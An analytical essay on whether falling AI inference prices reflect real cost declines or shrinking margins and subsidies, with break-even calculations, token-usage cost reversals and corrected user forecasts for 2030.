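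*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions. This cost 30 cents a question with a model OpenAI released in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a 725-fold fall. If that figure includes OpenAI's 80 percent price cut for Luna, the fall without the cut would still have been about 145-fold. If Luna now sells at a loss, part of the 725-fold fall is a new subsidy.

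In a price series, a change in profit margin looks just like an improvement in technology. The two are related by

fall in price = fall in cost × (1 − new margin) ÷ (1 − old margin)

where the margin is gross margin. If a seller's margin drops from 75 percent to zero while its price falls 13-fold, its cost has fallen only 3.25-fold. An economist, Nils Lehr, raised this objection in a comment on the article and expected that including the companies' losses would make the curve much flatter.

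Shrinking margins can explain part of one year's fall in prices, but not several years of it. A 13-fold yearly fall compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years. If the margin went from 75 percent to zero in that time, costs still fell about 550-fold, or 8.2-fold a year. If costs had fallen only threefold a year, sellers who began with a 75 percent margin would now spend about $20 serving customers for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI spent $2.60 per dollar of revenue on everything in 2025, including research. The cheapest models may be unusual, but losses that large would be hard to hide for long.

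Early prices seem to include a premium, though. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a newly reached score fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they suggest is that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, the fastest falls come partly from shrinking margins, and the slower rate is a safer guide to how the cost of an established product will change.

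Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the two causes. They found that prices for a given score fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They then examined open-weight models separately because they expected the hosts of those models to have little room for a markup. They found that closed-model prices fell somewhat faster and attributed the difference to competition. After dividing the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware prices, they estimated a gain of about threefold a year from better models and software.

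This is probably the best available way to separate cost from margin, but it uses the cheapest host at each date. If the cheapest hosts began selling at a loss during those months, as PitchBook suspects some do, their losses would look like software improvements.

The measured rate of price decline also depends on which models are included. Louis Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* uses list prices for all the models on sale, not just the cheapest at each level. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of existing models fell by only about 7 percent a year. New models offered more capability at similar prices, and adjusting for this gave a fall of about 40 percent a year, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 percent. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data lowered this estimate further.

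Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models appeared, and there was no fall in the first seven months of 2026. The trend a forecaster saw would therefore have depended on the period chosen, from steep in data ending in September 2025 to flat in data starting in January 2026. Zhu warns against forecasting from a period this short.

### A price war that looks like productivity

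Margins probably changed quickly in the spring of 2024. OpenAI cut its price for GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens, and DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a LessWrong forum post, notes that prices departed from a smooth trend around May 2024 and that cheap open models may have pushed down the prices of later closed ones. Prices of openly licensed models fell much less.

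Mingdeng Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* dates a shift from technology-driven to competition-driven price cuts to that same month. Du tested possible dates in a series of 60 price observations and chose the one with the strongest break, May 1, 2024. Only 16 observations come before it. The reported significance is overstated because the usual test assumes the researcher picked the date in advance. When the researcher instead searches for the best date, the statistic normally has to exceed about 5.9 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and Du's was 5.74. The events of that spring make the date believable, but the statistics add little support for it.

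Du nevertheless attributes 103.7 percent of the fall in cost to productivity and −0.9 percent to hardware. "Productivity" here is the residual that the measured inputs don't explain. A company that halved its price and accepted a loss would produce the same residual as one that learned to run its model on half the chips. If competition forced sellers to accept lower margins after May 2024, some of the residual must reflect those lower margins.

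The same problem is clearer in another part of the study, where Du measures efficiency by dividing models' quality by their price, with price as the only input. Any price cut therefore raises measured efficiency, even if the seller loses money. The index rose about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5 percent the following year. Engineers may have run out of easy improvements, but a burst of price cuts that then died down would produce the same figures.

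AI prices can keep falling for years if better software is cutting costs, but sellers can cut their margins only until they run out of money or patience, and then prices may rise again. A forecaster who mistakes a price war for productivity growth will predict that prices keep falling at a rate that depended partly on investors' money.

### How long until a discount is unnecessary

Falling costs are still the main reply to the worry about subsidies. If a service costs c to provide and sells for p, and its cost falls g-fold a year while the price stays the same, cost will meet price after

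ln(c ÷ p) ÷ ln(g) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. A service that costs three times its price breaks even in five months if costs fall 13-fold a year. The table gives the waiting time for several gaps and rates. Apart from the threefold rate, which Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for margins, the rates are price falls, so they may overstate how fast costs are falling.

| Yearly fall | Basis | Cost is 1.5 times price | 3 times | 10 times |
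|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Cheapest way to reach a score (Roodman) | 2 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 6-fold | Within the range found by Gundlach and colleagues | 3 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 3-fold | Their estimate for better models and software | 4 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| 1.7-fold | All list prices, adjusted for capability (*The Price of Intelligence*) | 10 months | 26 months | 54 months |

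Even the slowest rate would close a threefold gap in a little over two years, more than a decade less than Uber needed. If costs fell this fast, forecasts based on today's prices would be right about the price level, even though investors now pay part of the cost.

The calculation holds only if the price stays constant. That is realistic for a chatbot subscription, because the basic paid version of ChatGPT has cost $20 a month since 2023. But API prices tend to fall as costs do. If competition pushes prices down sixfold every time costs fall sixfold, a seller that starts by charging a third of its costs will always charge a third of its costs.

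It also assumes that customers keep buying the same thing. People who subscribe to an AI service expect access to new models, which are not getting cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks had risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If a customer always moves to the newest model and its cost doesn't fall, g is 1, log g is zero, and the gap never closes.

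Most customers are probably somewhere between these cases. A subscriber might pay $10 and cost $30 to serve, with half of that cost going to the newest model and half to older ones. If the older half gets 13 times cheaper in a year, the total falls to about $16, and it can never fall below the $15 spent on the newest model. Because the price is a third of the original cost, the discount becomes unnecessary only if the newest model accounts for less than a third of that cost. Many customers on OpenRouter, where most tokens go to models well below the top, would meet this condition, but programmers who always choose the best coding model would not.

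Growing use has a similar effect. If each customer uses h times as much computing each year as the year before, g in the formula becomes g ÷ h. If costs fall sixfold a year and use rises fourfold, a threefold gap takes 2.7 years to close instead of seven months. If use grows faster than costs fall, the subsidy grows every year.

### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

A forecaster who has only list prices may misjudge what a task costs. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of questions and compared each pair on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8 percent), the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78 percent below GPT-5.2's but cost 22 percent more over all the questions ($643 against $527).

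The reason was mostly thinking tokens, the text that a reasoning model produces while working towards an answer and that the customer pays for. Gemini 3 Flash used about 209 million of them and GPT-5.2 about 34 million. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of thinking tokens to zero, the number of reversals fell by 70 percent. The cost of a single question was also hard to predict, because the same model could use up to 9.7 times as many thinking tokens on one attempt as on another.

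A May version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) added agent tasks, and the share of reversals rose to 32 percent. Agents also differ by up to tenfold in how many steps they take for the same request. Agent work is the fastest-growing and most heavily discounted kind of use, so list prices may be a poorer guide to future costs than to past ones.

Still, in more than two thirds of the comparisons, the model that looked cheaper did cost less. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. Customers can choose a lower setting, and a model that thinks longer may give better answers.

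Other tests found that cost followed list price more closely. *Switchcraft* (2026) studied models that choose which software tool to use, and found that they ranked the same by actual cost as by list price, except that the two cheapest swapped places. Most of the cost came from the text the models read, so differences in how much they thought had less effect. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tested newer models as agents and found that price explained most of the variation in cost. GPT-6.1 Sol read slightly more text than the most expensive setting of OpenAI's Astra but cost a fifth as much.

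List prices are therefore a reasonable guide only when they differ by a large factor. The more serious risk for a forecast is that the number of tokens used per task changes over time. If the price per token falls sixfold but an agent uses four times as many tokens for the same job, the price of the job falls by only a third. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task directly but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen, because the only available token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026. Zhu withdrew an earlier claim that it had fallen.

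### Margin forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic missed

Even AI companies, which know their own costs, have forecast them badly. According to The Information, OpenAI expected a gross margin of 46 percent in 2025 and got 33 percent, down from 40 percent the year before. It spent 67 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue, about 24 percent more than the 54 cents it had planned. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it expected a margin of 40 percent for the year, below its earlier goal of 50 percent.

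The Information attributes OpenAI's trouble to cloud server costs that grew faster than revenue. During the same period, OpenAI was raising its revenue projections for the next five years. A company can correctly predict that demand will grow but still misjudge its profit, because customers who bring in more revenue also use more computing.

Such a miss can happen even while technology improves quickly. If the cost of a token halves and the average customer uses 2.5 times as many tokens, serving that customer costs 25 percent more, about the size of OpenAI's overrun. The available figures don't show how much of the overrun came from heavier use, free accounts or expensive servers rented at short notice. The problem was temporary at Anthropic, whose margin had risen well past its old goal by mid-2026.

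### Correcting one forecast

Reuters reported in November 2025 that OpenAI projected 2.6 billion weekly ChatGPT users in 2030, of whom 8.5 percent, or 220 million, would pay. Correcting this projection for discounts requires treating paying and free users separately.

Paying users as a group already cover the cost of serving them, so their forecast number needs no correction on that basis, though it might if prices had to cover all costs. OpenAI's revenue covered 38 percent of its costs in 2025. If that share were the same in 2030 and the company raised prices to close the gap, an elasticity of 0.7 would cut subscriptions by about half, to 112 million. This case is pessimistic because research spending would be spread over more than four times as many subscribers as in early 2026.

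The figure of 2.38 billion free users depends on whether advertising can cover the cost of serving them. Advertising is projected to bring in $2 per user in 2026, while serving each user costs about $5. Even if ad revenue stayed at $2, the free tier would break even by 2030 if the serving cost fell by about 21 percent a year. OpenAI projects ad revenue of up to $15 per user in 2030.

The table shows three cases in which OpenAI charges free users for the costs that advertising doesn't cover. The shares of users who stay are guesses, because nobody has tested how much they would pay.

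| Forecast for 2030 | Advertising succeeds | Advertising stalls | Advertising stalls and use doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of a free user | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Yearly advertising revenue per free user | $15 | $2 | $2 |
| Yearly charge needed | none | $3 | $8 |
| Share of free users who stay | all | half | one in ten |
| Free users, or former free users who now pay the charge | 2.38bn | 1.19bn | 0.24bn |
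| Subscribers | 220m | 220m | 112m |
| Weekly users | 2.6bn | 1.4bn | 0.35bn |

The range runs from the full forecast down to about an eighth of it, mostly because the cases assume different shares of free users would pay a few dollars a year. OpenAI would probably tighten the limits on free accounts instead of charging for them, so that each used only the computing that advertising covers. That is 40 percent of planned use in the middle case and 20 percent in the last one.

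The forecast of 2.6 billion users could still prove right after the subsidy ends, but multiplying that number by today's use per person would give far too high a forecast of electricity use or chip purchases.

### When forecasts come out too low

Discounts can also hide demand. When a seller charges too little for something scarce, customers want more than it can supply, so it limits how much they can have. Suppose a company can serve 100 units of work a month, and its customers want 150 units at $6 each and 110 at $10. It serves 100 units at either price. The usual correction for ending a discount would predict that use falls by more than a quarter, but use would not change.

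Anthropic was probably in a similar position in 2026, when it was short of computing capacity, so its customers' use depended partly on how many chips it could get. Forecasters who read slow growth during a shortage as weak demand will underestimate future use.

Caps distort data on individuals in the same way. In usage data, a subscriber who stops at the weekly limit looks the same as one who had finished working. If 30 of 100 subscribers hit the limit, the data show how much the other 70 want to use at that price, but only a minimum for the 30. A forecaster can estimate the missing demand from how much usage grows when a limit rises, provided nothing else changes at the same time.

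Companies also take years to reorganise around a new technology, whatever it costs. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power used in American factories around 1900 and took about two more decades to reach half, the historian Paul David wrote in 1990. Much of the gain came only after owners redesigned buildings laid out for steam engines. An AI forecast fitted to the first few years could miss a similar late rise. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien found in 1997 that Bass curves fitted to early data tend to underestimate the eventual market, often putting it not far above the number of people who have already adopted. Free accounts push the estimate up, and the two errors may not cancel out.

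For customers who pay by the token, the price is more likely to fall than to rise. If an API price includes a 75 percent margin and competition cuts the margin to 50 percent, the price halves with no change in technology. Use would then grow by 23 percent at a price elasticity of 0.3 and slightly more than double at 1.1. A forecaster who expects every AI price to rise once investors lose patience could be right about free accounts and the heaviest subscribers but would get the direction wrong for customers who pay by the token.
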